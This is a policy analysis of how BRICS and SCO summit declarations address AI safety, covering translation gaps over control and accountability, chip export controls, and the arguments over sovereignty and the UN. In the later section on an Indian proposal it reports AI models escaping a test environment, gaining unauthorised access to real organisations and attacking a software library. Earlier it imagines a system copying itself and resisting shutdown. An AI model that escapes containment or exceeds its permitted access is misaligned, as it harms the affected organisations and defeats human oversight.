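In both languages, the leaders promise to improve AI technology itself, which goes further than promising to use it well. A government could cite the sentence in support of tests, since showing that a system has become more reliable requires measuring its reliability. But the leaders don't set a level of safety that a system must reach, or say whether the risks they have in mind come from the most capable models or from faults in everyday systems such as traffic cameras.

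#### One word for safety and security

In English, *safety* usually means protection from harm that a system causes, including by accident, and *security* means protection from hostile people. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) and the Russian *bezopasnost* (безопасность) each cover both. In the Tianjin pledge, the Chinese word has an ending that makes it a quality of the technology, so it is unlikely to mean "national security" there. It could still mean either that the AI does not cause accidents or that attackers cannot break into it or turn it against its users.

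When Chinese officials discuss AI, they use *anquan*, the same word they use for the security of states. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which China (2025) submitted to a United Nations commission, calls on countries to follow a shared "*anquan* concept", meaning a view of international security, and to give equal weight to development and *anquan*. Translators have to choose an English word each time. Geopolitechs's translation of the SCO leaders' separate statement on AI has "safe and responsible AI" in one item and a balance between "development and security" in the next, while the Russian text uses the same root in both.

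Drafters can distinguish safety from security in both Chinese and Russian. In the nuclear field, safety means preventing accidents, and security means preventing theft and sabotage. The leaders adopted a declaration on both in Bishkek. Its Chinese title uses *anquan* for safety and *anbao* (安保) for security, while its Russian title marks nuclear security by adding the word "physical". The leaders made no such distinction for AI, so engineers who want to prevent accidents and security services that want to keep out foreign software can both rely on the Tianjin pledge.

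#### Controllability in Chinese, accountability in Russian

The official Chinese and Russian texts match on six of the seven qualities. They differ on the one that matters most for human control. The Chinese text has *kekongxing* (可控性), literally "controllability", while the Russian has *podotchetnost* (подотчётность), which means "accountability".

Accountability means that somebody must explain what happened and answer for it, which can come after the harm. Controllability means that somebody can direct or stop a system while it is running. A company could be fully accountable for a system that it could not stop, and the authorities would then know whom to punish for damage that nobody could have prevented.

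The Chinese wording is part of an older formula. China used it in July 2024, the month of the Astana summit, in the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), which calls for "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness" in AI. Xi Jinping used similar words in Johannesburg a year earlier. It seems likely that the Chinese drafters in Tianjin used their government's standard term, while the Russian drafters kept the word from Astana.

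The Chinese word for "controllability" leaves open who should be in control. It could mean that operators can correct or switch off a model, which is the sense that matters for loss of control, or that a state can control how people use the technology. In Chinese technology policy, "secure and controllable" has long described equipment that foreign suppliers cannot cut off or tamper with. The leaders do not define the term. The ten members promised to improve AI's accountability in the Russian text and its controllability in the Chinese text, so it would be wrong to say that they all promised to keep AI under human control.

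### The leaders' AI statement and India's absence

On the same day in Tianjin, the SCO's leaders issued a short, stand-alone statement on AI, mostly about cooperation. In the Russian text (2025), they commit to linking AI infrastructure, training specialists, expanding exchanges between universities and promoting investment. They also support a central role for the United Nations.

The leaders mention risk only in the preamble, which says that overcoming AI's "potential risks and challenges" requires more international cooperation. Two of the seven actions they list are relevant to safety. One is to develop a dialogue on AI that respects state sovereignty, in which members coordinate their strategies, regulations and technical standards and promote "safe and responsible" development and trusted AI systems. The other is for international regulation of AI to balance development with safety,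 or security. The coordinated standards, like those in the Rio statement, could eventually lead to tests, but the leaders do not ask for any.

The statement was issued in the name of the Council of Heads of State, which includes all ten members. Its opening sentence omits India, listing only the leaders of Belarus, Iran, Kazakhstan, China, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. But India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, is among the ten signatories in both official-language versions of the Tianjin Declaration, so India accepted the pledge on safety and controllability.

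India's absence from the list is almost certainly deliberate. The leaders' statements of the same day on the digital economy and on science and technology open in the name of the member states' leaders, without listing countries. The Tianjin Declaration mentions seven separate statements that the leaders adopted, on subjects from drugs to energy, but not the one on AI. If it had, Modi would have signed a text that recorded the AI statement's adoption. The list of nine resembles the list of Belt and Road supporters in SCO declarations, which also omits India.

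India has not published a reason. It probably did not object to the wording on risk, which is weaker than the pledge that Modi signed. It is more likely to have objected to the passage welcoming two Chinese initiatives on AI capacity-building, a plan and a group of countries. Because India competes with China, it may also have opposed the commitments to link infrastructure and coordinate regulation. India has not rejected AI cooperation in the SCO altogether. Its science ministry signed the 2022 programme, and its foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, took part in the Moscow meeting where the heads of delegation supported further cooperation based on the AI statement.

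### Misuse in the Bishkek Declaration

SCO officials paid little attention to AI risk in the months before the Bishkek summit. When the heads of the members' digital agencies met on 27 April 2026, they discussed the use of AI in public administration, according to SESEC's *Shanghai Cooperation Organization Advance Digital Infrastructure and AI Cooperation in Kyrgyzstan* (2026). In their statement of 24 July (SCO, 2026), the foreign ministers called for a digital environment that respects "the technological sovereignty of states" but did not mention AI.

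In Bishkek on 1 September 2026, the leaders replaced the Tianjin pledge on AI with a new sentence. In the SCO's Chinese text of the Bishkek Declaration (2026), they say that countries must ensure the safe and responsible application of AI. They add that they do not allow its misuse "deliberately to endanger human life and health" or to harm the sovereignty, security and territorial integrity of states. The sentence uses *anquan* for both the "safe" application of AI and the "security" of states.

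The leaders also moved the passage on AI, which had followed science and innovation in the Astana and Tianjin statements. In the Bishkek statement, it comes between a passage on terrorism, separatism and extremism on the internet and one on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They now treat AI partly as a matter of international security, which BRICS leaders did not do in New Delhi eleven days later.

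The statement is the first in which SCO leaders name death and injury as possible results of AI misuse. Its wording on this would cover a terrorist group using an AI model to design a pathogen, or a government using one to attack another country's power grid. It sets no minimum scale, so it would also cover a single poisoning. The leaders call for compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention a few paragraphs later but do not connect it with AI.

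The sentence depends on what people intend. The Chinese word for "deliberately", *xuyi* (蓄意), comes directly before the phrase about life and health. The word "misuse" applies to both that phrase and the one about sovereignty and security, and misuse requires a user, although one could argue that "deliberately" applies only to life and health. A company might train a model to run a chemical plant, and the model might cause an explosion that nobody wanted. Or a system might copy itself to other computers and resist its operators' attempts to shut it down. Many people could die in either case without anyone having misused AI to kill them.

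The call for "safe and responsible application" covers some accidents, such as those a hospital might cause by relying on an untested system to set drug doses. But the leaders ask only for care in applying AI, and a developer could lose control of a model during training or internal testing, before anyone had applied it. The Tianjin pledge to improve the technology itself is more relevant to that danger, but the leaders left it out of the Bishkek text. They have not withdrawn the pledge, and may have omitted it because the Bishkek text is much shorter than the Tianjin one.

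CADE's English summary, *SCO expands cooperation on AI, computing and information security* (2026), omits the word "deliberately" when it reports that the leaders want to prevent people from using AI to harm others or to threaten states. Readers might therefore think that the leaders had also addressed reckless use.

The part about states could apply to much more than attacks. Some governments regard criticism, independence movements or foreign news as threats to their security or territorial integrity. Since the leaders do not say who decides what counts as harm, a government could call it misuse when a foreign chatbot gives an unwelcome answer about a disputed border. An agreement built on this wording could restrict what models tell people without limiting dangerous abilities.

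### The unpublished memorandum

Directly after the sentence on misuse, the leaders stress "the importance of signing" a memorandum of understanding on AI between the member states. It is reasonable to treat 1 September 2026 as the date they signed it. K-News (2026), a Kyrgyz outlet, includes it in a list of 28 documents signed at the summit. CADE gives the same total and separately reports that members signed the AI memorandum. IPD took the leaders' wording to mean that members had yet to sign it, but the declaration uses much the same wording for a memorandum on climate change, which K-News also lists as signed.

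It is still unclear whether India signed the AI memorandum. K-News gives its title as a memorandum "between the governments of the SCO member states", which suggests that all ten signed, but the 2025 AI statement had an equally inclusive title and India was not part of it. The Hitavada's *SCO leaders sign Bishkek Declaration marking regional alliance's 25th anniversary summit* (2026) reports that Modi and the other leaders signed a number of documents. These may not include the AI memorandum, which K-News lists separately from the documents that the heads of state signed.

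The declaration makes it more likely than not that India signed the memorandum, but only a list of signatories could confirm it. The leaders wrote that "the parties" stress the importance of the memorandum, without listing its supporters as they did in their Belt and Road paragraph. If India had refused to sign, its diplomats would probably have asked for a similar list.

The text of the memorandum does not appear to be public either. It could contain a plan to report accidents or share test results, or it could just list conferences. It may address misuse, since the leaders mentioned it as a follow-up to their sentence on that subject. The other AI document from Bishkek is a concept for developing data centres, computing capacity and an AI industry.

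### The three questions, and a comparison with BRICS

SCO leaders do not name frontier risk. The Bishkek sentence is broad enough to cover catastrophic misuse, and it is more direct about loss of life than anything in the BRICS leaders' Rio statement on AI. But the leaders do not mention large-scale harm or the most capable models, and the wording on misuse does not cover loss of control. The word "frontier" in English versions of the Tianjin Declaration can mislead. The leaders take note of a proposed "frontier technology" cooperation mechanism, but the Russian version refers to "advanced and breakthrough technologies" in general.

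In their published texts on AI, SCO members have never asked for models to be tested for dangerous abilities or behaviour. By contrast, in Astana and again in Tianjin, they called for a legally binding protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention with an effective mechanism for inspection or verification, though they dropped that request from the shorter Bishkek text. For AI, they have not gone beyond agreeing to coordinate technical standards, and India did not join the statement containing that agreement.

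The Chinese text of the Tianjin Declaration arguably addresses human control of AI, because "controllability" implies that somebody has a means of control. The Russian text uses "accountability", which does not imply this. A consensus text is only as strong as the meaning that all members accepted, so the SCO as a whole has not addressed human control.

| | BRICS | SCO |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier risk | Not named; leaders mention AGI, "long-term risks" and malicious use | Not named; leaders reject deliberate harm to life and health |
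| Evaluation | Independent audits, but only against bias | None in the published texts |
| Human control | "Ultimate authority and oversight from humans" | "Controllability" in Chinese, "accountability" in Russian |
| Military use | Excluded from the Rio guidelines | No exclusion in the leaders' AI wording |
| India's position | Accepted the AI statement | Not among the leaders behind the 2025 AI statement |

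The four countries that belong to both blocs had accepted the BRICS wording on human authority eight weeks before the Tianjin summit, so the weaker SCO wording does not show that any of them objects to human control in principle. One of the other six SCO members may have resisted stronger language. Alternatively, nobody may have proposed any, and the drafters may have just added to the sentence from Astana.

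## The blocs' own case: access, sovereignty and a central role for the United Nations

BRICS and SCO leaders have written much more about sharing AI than about its dangers, and supporters of the blocs' priorities agree with this emphasis. *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective* (Jiang, 2026), which a team at Fudan University in Shanghai wrote for a forum at China's World AI Conference, presents their case most fully. The "Global South" means developing countries as a group.

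### The argument

The case has four steps.

1. Being shut out of AI is itself a harm, because a country without it falls further behind in income and public services.
2. Rules that a few rich states write for everyone lack legitimacy.
3. A state without computing power and trained people cannot manage AI's risks, whatever rules it signs.
4. Governments should therefore widen access first and work through a forum where every state has a seat, which means the United Nations. Detailed safety rules can follow.

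At the Rio summit, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said AI "must not become a privilege for a handful of countries" or a tool of manipulation for millionaires, as quoted by D'Auria in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*. Modi made a similar appeal at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026. According to Jiang, he criticised countries and companies that develop AI behind closed doors as a strategic asset, and wanted them to share it as a "global public good".

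On legitimacy, Jiang argues that rich countries took the lead in 2023, when the G7, a group of large Western economies and Japan, started its own process on AI rules. The European Union also influences rules elsewhere, because companies that want to sell in Europe often apply European rules worldwide. Jiang adds that the United States and Europe rarely discuss helping other countries build digital skills. In Rio, BRICS leaders responded by claiming digital sovereignty, meaning each state's right to set its own rules for data, networks and AI on its territory.

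In the same statement, the leaders linked capacity to risk by saying they wanted poorer countries to get help with risk management. According to Cardoso, they want the UN at the centre because they expect this to reduce risks, widen access and make it easier for governments to compare policies.

China Daily's *BRICS pivotal in formulating AI rules* (2026) quotes Jiang Qingquan, a scholar at Xiamen University of Technology, as saying that the world must ensure all countries can use AI "before discussing its regulation". China Daily is a state-run newspaper, but Jiang was not speaking for the Chinese government.

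The Fudan team gives three motives for BRICS cooperation on AI: development, influence over international rules, and security. Jiang uses "security" to mean escaping dependence on Western technology and rules, rather than protection from dangerous AI systems. The report's Chinese edition describes members as wanting "independent and controllable" computing power. "Controllable", which also appears in the SCO's Tianjin pledge, clearly refers here to a state's control over its own supply.

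### The grievance over chips

Developers train the most capable models on thousands of specialised chips, mostly designed by American companies such as Nvidia. In Rio, BRICS leaders called for cooperation to ease access to AI technologies and "critical components", and for removing barriers to finance for AI research. "Critical components" must include chips, although the passage Cardoso quotes mentions neither chips nor the United States. Jiang is more direct and accuses some Western countries of "suppression".

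The United States has been tightening its controls on chip exports to China since October 2022, with some reversals. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses such exports, went furthest in January 2025, when its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* set out a worldwide licensing system. Jiang notes that the system put China, Russia and Iran in the strictest of three tiers and nearly every other BRICS member in the middle tier. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the system.

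In January 2026, BIS eased sales of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). It had previously presumed it would refuse licences for these sales, but now considers them case by case. In May, however, BIS confirmed that an earlier licence requirement also covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

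The latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, deals with remote access, where a company that cannot import chips rents time on them in another country's data centre. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or any other place under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model. Linked data centres count as one. Centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

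The same rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Brazil and Indonesia are BRICS members, and Malaysia and Thailand are BRICS partners. BIS cites the risk that chips will be diverted. Qualifying users with headquarters in the United States are exempt, so an American cloud company may be able to bring chips into Brazil without a licence while a Brazilian ministry could not.

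Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, stresses that this is a licensing system and not an embargo, but says it could affect a supercomputer that Brazil's government plans to buy. The Brazilian Report (2026), in *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips*, says BIS never explained why it included Brazil, and suspects the reason is a project under construction in the port of Pecém, where TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese, has planned a data centre. On 17 November, Brazil's government was still assessing the effects, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026).

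The blocs' declarations predate this rule, so it can't explain their wording, but it will probably strengthen the grievance. In its announcement, BIS (2026) gives national security as the reason and does not mention accidents or loss of control, so supporters of a safety agreement would struggle to present the rule to Brazil as a safety measure. They might also need similar tools, such as a threshold for computing power and a duty to know who is using a data centre. Brazil and Indonesia have now experienced those tools as restrictions imposed by another country, and their diplomats may suspect that a threshold in a safety agreement is a disguised export control.

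### What exclusion costs

Exclusion from AI clearly does harm. Xu Shan, of a Chinese centre for AI cooperation with BRICS, gave China Daily examples of how AI could help people: pest detection for remote farmers, help with diagnosis in hospitals short of doctors, and services in minority languages.

But few of these benefits require a frontier model. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that models of a suitable size could serve the vast majority of uses, according to Jiang. If Vaishnaw is right, most developing countries would lose little from an agreement that limited only frontier models.

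The word "access" also covers very different needs. Jiang reports that only about 55 per cent of Ethiopians had electricity in 2022, while China accounted for 61 per cent of the world's AI patents that year. Ending every US export control would help China a great deal, because it mainly needs better chips, but would do very little for Ethiopia, which needs power lines and internet connections.

The blocs' supporters can reply that smaller models often depend on larger ones. Developers can train a small model on the output of a large one, and the large model's owner may raise the price or cut off access. This is a reasonable worry for a country that plans to run its hospitals or tax office on AI. However, it is a reason to guarantee access rather than to leave frontier models unregulated, and a safety agreement could include such a guarantee.

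### Does legitimacy require the UN?

There are moral and practical reasons to take the demand for legitimacy seriously. An AI catastrophe could harm people in countries that had no part in building the system, so those countries have a claim to a say in the rules. States may also reject rules they consider unfair. India and Pakistan, both now SCO members, never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, and both tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

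Jiang has some good evidence that rich countries dominate rule-making. For example, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, the United States holds at least half the voting rights in 11 of 39 international standards organisations. But other countries have gained influence outside the UN. The series of AI summits that started in Britain in 2023 reached New Delhi in 2026, and Jiang writes that developing countries had a growing say over the agenda there. In July 2026, BRICS members signed an agreement in Bengaluru to cooperate on standards, according to China Daily.

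BRICS members do not all put the UN first either. In Jiang's account, Brazil, India, Egypt and the UAE do, while South Africa, Indonesia and Ethiopia work largely through regional organisations, and Russia prefers BRICS and the SCO. A UN agreement could also end up as vague as the blocs' declarations, since it would need support from many more governments. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, could agree on limits sooner by themselves.

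The blocs can fairly reply that their leaders ask for a central role for the UN, which leaves room for smaller groups to negotiate first. They can add that states invited to sign a finished agreement have much less influence over it than states that helped to draft it. This argument is strong for rules that would bind every country, but much weaker against limits that the United States and China might place on their own developers, because neither needs the UN's permission to restrain its own companies.

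The blocs' demand for UN governance also conflicts somewhat with their demand for digital sovereignty. A state can consent to a UN treaty without giving up its sovereignty, but an effective safety agreement would probably require it to let outsiders check what its developers are doing. A government that insists on making all its own AI rules may object to such checks even if the UN runs them.

### Does capacity-building make AI safer?

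Capacity-building means helping countries gain the skills, computing power and data they need for AI. Its effect on safety depends on what it funds. Training regulators to investigate accidents makes AI safer, but a new data centre makes more AI possible and may or may not improve safety, depending on who runs it and for what purpose.

Some of the members' existing capacity is clearly useful for safety. Jiang reports that Brazil's data protection authority requires reports of major algorithmic failures, and it needs staff who understand those reports to use them. At the AI Impact Summit, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies promised to strengthen testing in languages that AI developers have neglected, including India's 22 official ones. The stated purpose was accuracy and cultural fit, but such testing could also help safety, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in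 Tamil, and local experts are best placed to notice.

Other efforts are mainly commercial. According to China Daily, the Chinese centre where Xu Shan works has arranged 55 events to match AI companies with customers and trained 105 senior officials from 58 countries. The newspaper does not say how much of the training was about risk.

India's public pool of computing power could make AI safer or less safe. Vaishnaw announced in February that the government would add 20,000 chips to the existing 38,000, for start-ups, researchers and students who could not otherwise afford them. More people will be able to train models, including some who are careless about safety. But the government decides who may use the hardware, which private companies run, so it could require safety tests as a condition of use. It would have less control over developers who rented the same amount of computing power abroad.

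States do need capacity to manage risk, but that need supports a narrower programme than the blocs want. It justifies paying for regulators, testing laboratories and enough computing power to run tests. It does not follow that a country needs its own frontier model to be safe, and each additional frontier developer is another place where something could go wrong.

### Does access have to come first?

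Even if the first three steps are right, it does not follow that safety rules should wait. Governments can negotiate about access and safety at the same time, and delaying the rules is harmful because developers keep making more capable models.

Jiang Qingquan's strict order also goes further than many of the blocs' own texts and supporters. In Rio, the BRICS leaders asked for both access and attention to risk. The Fudan team calls development and security "two sides of the same coin" and recommends that BRICS countries jointly research several urgent problems, including "the risks of AI losing control". Modi wanted AI platforms to be a "glass box" with transparent and verifiable safety rules.

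The best argument for putting access first is that developing countries may lose bargaining power once rich countries have the safety rules they want. Rich countries may then lose interest in sharing technology. Developing countries have some reason to expect this, because rich countries promised in 2009 to provide 100 billion dollars a year in climate finance by 2020 but reached that level only in 2022.

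Among BRICS members, though, mainly China has this bargaining power, because only its companies come close to the frontier. Ethiopia, for example, builds no frontier models, so it cannot offer to limit them. Poorer members would probably do better with an agreement whose technology-sharing duties and safety rules took effect on the same day.

### Where the members differ

The table summarises the main differences as Jiang describes them. Jiang gives a Chinese view of the other members, and the Fudan team is openly sceptical of India's ambition to lead the Global South on AI.

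| Country | Main emphasis | Position on Western technology |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Inclusion, data protection and green AI | Looks for alternatives through international cooperation |
| India | Public digital services and national computing power | Depends on it heavily, with safeguards |
| Russia | Technological independence | Forced by sanctions to replace it |
| China | Industrial development and infrastructure abroad | Restricted access to advanced chips |
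| South Africa | A voice for Africa and wide access | Looks for alternatives through international cooperation |
| Saudi Arabia and the UAE | Computing centres powered by their own energy | Depend on it heavily, with safeguards |

Brazil's priorities are clearest in the Rio statement, which the leaders adopted while Brazil held the chair. Cardoso quotes a passage on job losses, the intensity of work and "the dignity of workers". India promotes what it calls digital public infrastructure, shared systems such as its national identity scheme and instant payment network. It also encourages Amazon, Microsoft and Google to build data centres in India in return for joint research and training, so it has less reason than Russia to want to break with Western suppliers.

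Russia has had little access to Nvidia's best chips since 2022 and is paying for its own. Jiang writes that Russia sees BRICS partly as a way around Western technology restrictions. Because Jiang is a sympathetic source, this gives some support to American fears that chips sold to one member could end up with another.

China has a commercial interest in access as well as a political one. The Fudan team wants Chinese companies expanding abroad to prioritise projects in BRICS countries, and recommends using the Belt and Road programme to build data centres and networks. The host countries could end up depending on Chinese suppliers instead of American ones. Jiang acknowledges that India is wary of dominant technological powers "from either East or West".

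Saudi Arabia and the UAE have already signed agreements with the United States that give them advanced technology under strict security standards, according to Jiang. Before Microsoft invested 1.5 billion dollars in the Emirati company G42 in 2024, the US government required G42 to give up equipment from China's Huawei. These conditions were meant to keep technology away from China rather than to make AI safe, but they suggest that some governments in the group would accept outside checks on their data centres in exchange for chips.

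## Two outside views: the blocs as an obstacle and the blocs as possible support

Analysts disagree about how the blocs' priorities would affect an international safety agreement that limits frontier models or requires checks on them. Some expect the blocs to obstruct one, while others think the blocs' statements and membership could help bring one about. A third group doubts that the blocs matter much either way, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese.

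### The blocs as an obstacle

Most of the critics write for Western research institutes, and they worry mainly about Chinese and Russian influence, human rights or American companies' markets. Few discuss loss of control, but their arguments still apply to it, because anyone who wanted to limit frontier models would face the same governments in the same forums.

#### Sovereignty as a shield

Inspectors checking a frontier model need access to the company that built it and perhaps to the data centre where it runs. BRICS leaders wrote in Rio that global governance of AI "must operate under national regulatory frameworks" and respect sovereignty. A government could fairly cite that line to refuse inspectors access.

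*PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) lists the Rio statement and the SCO's Tianjin Declaration among examples of the state-centred language that China promotes. Wang is concerned that rights such as free expression suffer when each state's own law comes first. Putting national law first could also weaken international safety standards, because a company's home government could declare a model safe under its own law and other countries would have no agreed right to see the evidence.

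This problem also arises outside the blocs. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper on American policy, describes a general tension between controlling advanced AI and respecting every country's sovereignty. It recommends that the United States focus on governance at home.

The Rio guideline on sovereignty could also help AI safety. BRICS leaders list "ensuring safety and security of their citizens from AI risks" among the things each state has a right to do. A state could rely on those words to demand tests of a foreign model before allowing it into the country, but not to inspect a data centre abroad.

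#### The choice of forum

Critics also doubt China's reasons for wanting the UN at the centre. *China's Pivot on Global AI*, a Carnegie Endowment essay (Basu, 2026), describes the UN as a body that China "increasingly believes it can control". In 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution that linked AI with development and national sovereignty. China and Zambia also co-chair a group of about eighty countries and UN bodies that promotes AI capacity-building.

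Basu expects China to use the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in July 2025, to settle positions with friendly states before UN meetings. When Basu wrote in May 2026, developing countries had not backed the body. Two months later, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed as founders, according to The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026). That is progress for China, but the founders are still a small minority of the UN's 193 members. The Strategist, which is hostile to China's plans, notes that in 2008 China and Russia proposed a treaty against weapons in space, revised it in 2014 and won few supporters.

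Even an impartial UN process might be too slow. If negotiators took five years to agree on rules while developers released new models every few months, the rules could describe systems no longer in use. Mahrenbach and Papa, in *BRICS Wants to Shape Global AI Governance, Too*, see promise in the bloc but also contrast AI's rapid pace with the slow pace of multilateral diplomacy.

Wang adds that China often refuses commitments made outside its preferred forums. In September 2024 it did not sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI, and it refused to endorse a blueprint for military AI that dozens of countries backed in Seoul. But at a follow-up meeting in Spain in early 2026, the United States also did not endorse the joint declaration.

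UN talks on AI could produce something substantive. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from NYU's Center on International Cooperation, proposes that the UN Dialogue, a new forum for governments on AI, should produce a common framework for testing frontier models, with shared risk categories and thresholds for disclosure. BRICS leaders promised in Rio to help put the Dialogue into operation. But a university centre's proposal is weak evidence of what governments would accept, and it doesn't show how quickly they would accept it.

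#### Chinese and Russian aims

In Defense One's *Russia aims to ride the BRICS to AI victory* (2025), Ivana Stradner and Emily Hester of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argue that Russia, short of technology and talent after years of sanctions, is using BRICS to build a parallel AI industry. Russia has led the formation of a BRICS AI Alliance for joint research and regulation, and has urged members to adopt its own code of AI ethics. Stradner and Hester want the United States to apply chip export controls to every country in the Alliance, partly to make neutral members keep their distance from BRICS.

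*Shanghai Cooperation Organisation Summit in China Consolidates the Anti-West Bloc* (Polish Institute of International Affairs, 2025) makes a similar charge against the SCO. But it also explains that India, the member most wary of China, moved closer to Beijing that summer because the United States had just imposed 50 per cent tariffs on Indian goods. If American pressure had that effect, the export controls that Stradner and Hester recommend could drive neutral countries towards Moscow and Beijing instead of away from them.

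A government can want power over AI rules and also want those rules to prevent a catastrophe, so seeking influence does not by itself amount to obstruction. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) suggest how the two aims might conflict. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, they argue that Chinese authorities have so far understood the safety of a model mainly as the security of the regime.

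One Chinese standard requires developers to sample 4,000 items from each source of training data and to reject the source if more than 5 per cent contain "illegal and negative" information. A Chinese government think tank's safety benchmark also covers "sensitive politics", such as territorial sovereignty. If negotiators borrowed such tests, governments could evaluate a model's opinions and neglect its dangerous abilities. Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge, though, that China and the United States both want to keep AI from bioterrorists and cybercriminals. An agreement limited to those dangers would avoid much of the conflict.

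### The blocs as possible support

Supporters can begin with what the members accepted in Rio, where the leaders of China, Russia, India and Iran all endorsed ultimate human authority over AI, attention to long-term risks and prudence towards AGI. A negotiator could ask these governments to spell out those commitments rather than make new ones. They could turn "ultimate authority" into a duty on developers to show that they can shut a model down. To address "long-term risks", they could ask the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN expert body that the leaders also backed, to study loss of control.

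Some governments, however, may have accepted these phrases only because they were vague. Making them precise would then reopen the disagreement that the drafters had avoided, so supporters also need to show that the blocs are a useful place to have that argument.

#### Who is in the room

Mahrenbach and Papa argued in 2024 that international AI rules will be legitimate only if a diverse group of countries takes part. Most AI talks at the time took place in forums that left out most of the Global South, such as the G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. BRICS could gather the views of African and South Asian countries and turn them into shared positions.

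Belli (2025), in *Analysing the AI Sovereignty Debate through the Experience of BRICS Countries*, adds that enlargement has given BRICS more bargaining power. Belli thinks the members could combine national control over AI with joint rule-making. Enlargement has also brought in more differing legal systems, which makes it harder for the members to agree.

China's membership is the other reason to see the blocs as possible support. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that China was discussing the catastrophic dangers of frontier models in more specific terms than before, as well as the case for international coordination, while investing heavily in the technology. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which it presents as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The Strategist reports that Xi said in Shanghai in July 2026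 that there was a need for AI always to be under human control. If his government means preventing AI systems from escaping human control, it could use the blocs to make that case to countries that have had little part in Western-led safety talks.

Those countries may have their own reasons to listen. Brookings' *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* argues that spending on safety helps emerging economies to innovate. For example, hospitals and banks will adopt AI more readily if they can trust it. Eileen Donahoe, a former American diplomat, argues in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* that states can influence safety rules without building frontier models. Donahoe's two examples are the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on AI risks, and a list of research priorities agreed in Singapore.

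In *Bridging the AI Divide*, Mukherjee calls for a permanent scientific panel on AI safety and opportunities, based in the Global South and similar to the UN's climate panel. It would give developing countries expertise that does not depend on the United States or China. But it might duplicate the work of the UN Panel on AI, and BRICS leaders have said that countries must avoid duplication "at all costs".

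#### An Indian proposal

The most detailed plan for using the BRICS connection comes from a critic of the New Delhi Declaration. Mithun MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, complains that the leaders treated safety as one item on a list and offered no restraint on frontier development. OpenAI had disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations.

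The leaders had two months to take account of the OpenAI disclosure, although drafting had probably begun well before it. They had almost no time to consider another incident that Mithun MK mentions, an attack by OpenAI agents on the software library RubyGems. Reuters reported it on 11 September, the day before the leaders adopted the declaration.

Mithun MK wants India to propose a temporary slowdown to the United States, China and other frontier states. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, with access to training systems and incident reports. Governments would agree on levels of ability that trigger more tests or a temporary halt, and would set a date to review the arrangement. India would have to combine this with wider access to AI, because a pause alone would only preserve the American and Chinese lead.

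This is much closer to a safety agreement than anything the blocs have issued. But Mithun MK doesn't ask BRICS to negotiate it, and says the next step doesn't require another paragraph in a summit statement. India's place in a forum with China would help start the conversation, but the talks would happen elsewhere.

According to Digital Watch's *AI governance talks deepen as BRICS aligns national approaches*, Russia's chief BRICS negotiator, Sergey Ryabkov, said that members were aligning national positions rather than writing binding standards, and that no common BRICS rules on AI had emerged. So supporters can hope that BRICS members will come to other talks better prepared, but they have little reason to expect the bloc itself to produce a safety agreement.

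### The view that Washington and Beijing will decide

Celso Amorim, chief foreign policy adviser to President Lula of Brazil, a BRICS member, told a security conference in Rio in June 2026 that "what we see today are two poles, the United States and China," according to The Star's *Latin America and Europe are bystanders in the US-China AI race* (2026). Semafor reported in May that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, likewise calls the two countries the "AI superpowers".

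Sceptics therefore see the blocs' wording as a minor matter. The two governments could cover nearly all frontier models by limiting their own developers, whether or not BRICS approved, and no declaration by Brazil or Kazakhstan could replace those limits if they refused.

The diplomacy of autumn 2026 gives the sceptics some support. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in September. Days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, a subject that the Rio statement on AI does not mention. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that, according to the White House, the two governments also agreed on Trump's preferred name for the technology.

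In November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. They agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BRICS leaders had excluded military uses from their guidelines.

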